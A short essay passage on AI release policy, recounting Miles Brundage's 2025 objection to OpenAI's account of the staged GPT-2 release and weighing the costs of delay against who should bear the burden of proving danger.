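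Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who worked on the release of GPT-2, objected in 2025 to the company's explanation that it had withheld the model because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, making it an early case of iterative deployment. He worried that, under the new account, a company would slow down only if there were overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

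The best reply to Brundage is that delay does harm too. If any plausible fear were enough to hold back a model, people would lose useful tools over harms that never happened, and the widespread misuse of GPT-2 that people feared did not happen. But the dispute over San Francisco's "anecdotes" of stalled cars shows why it matters who has to supply the evidence. AI companies hold most of the records of how their systems fail, so requiring critics to prove the danger first would favor release even when the danger was real.
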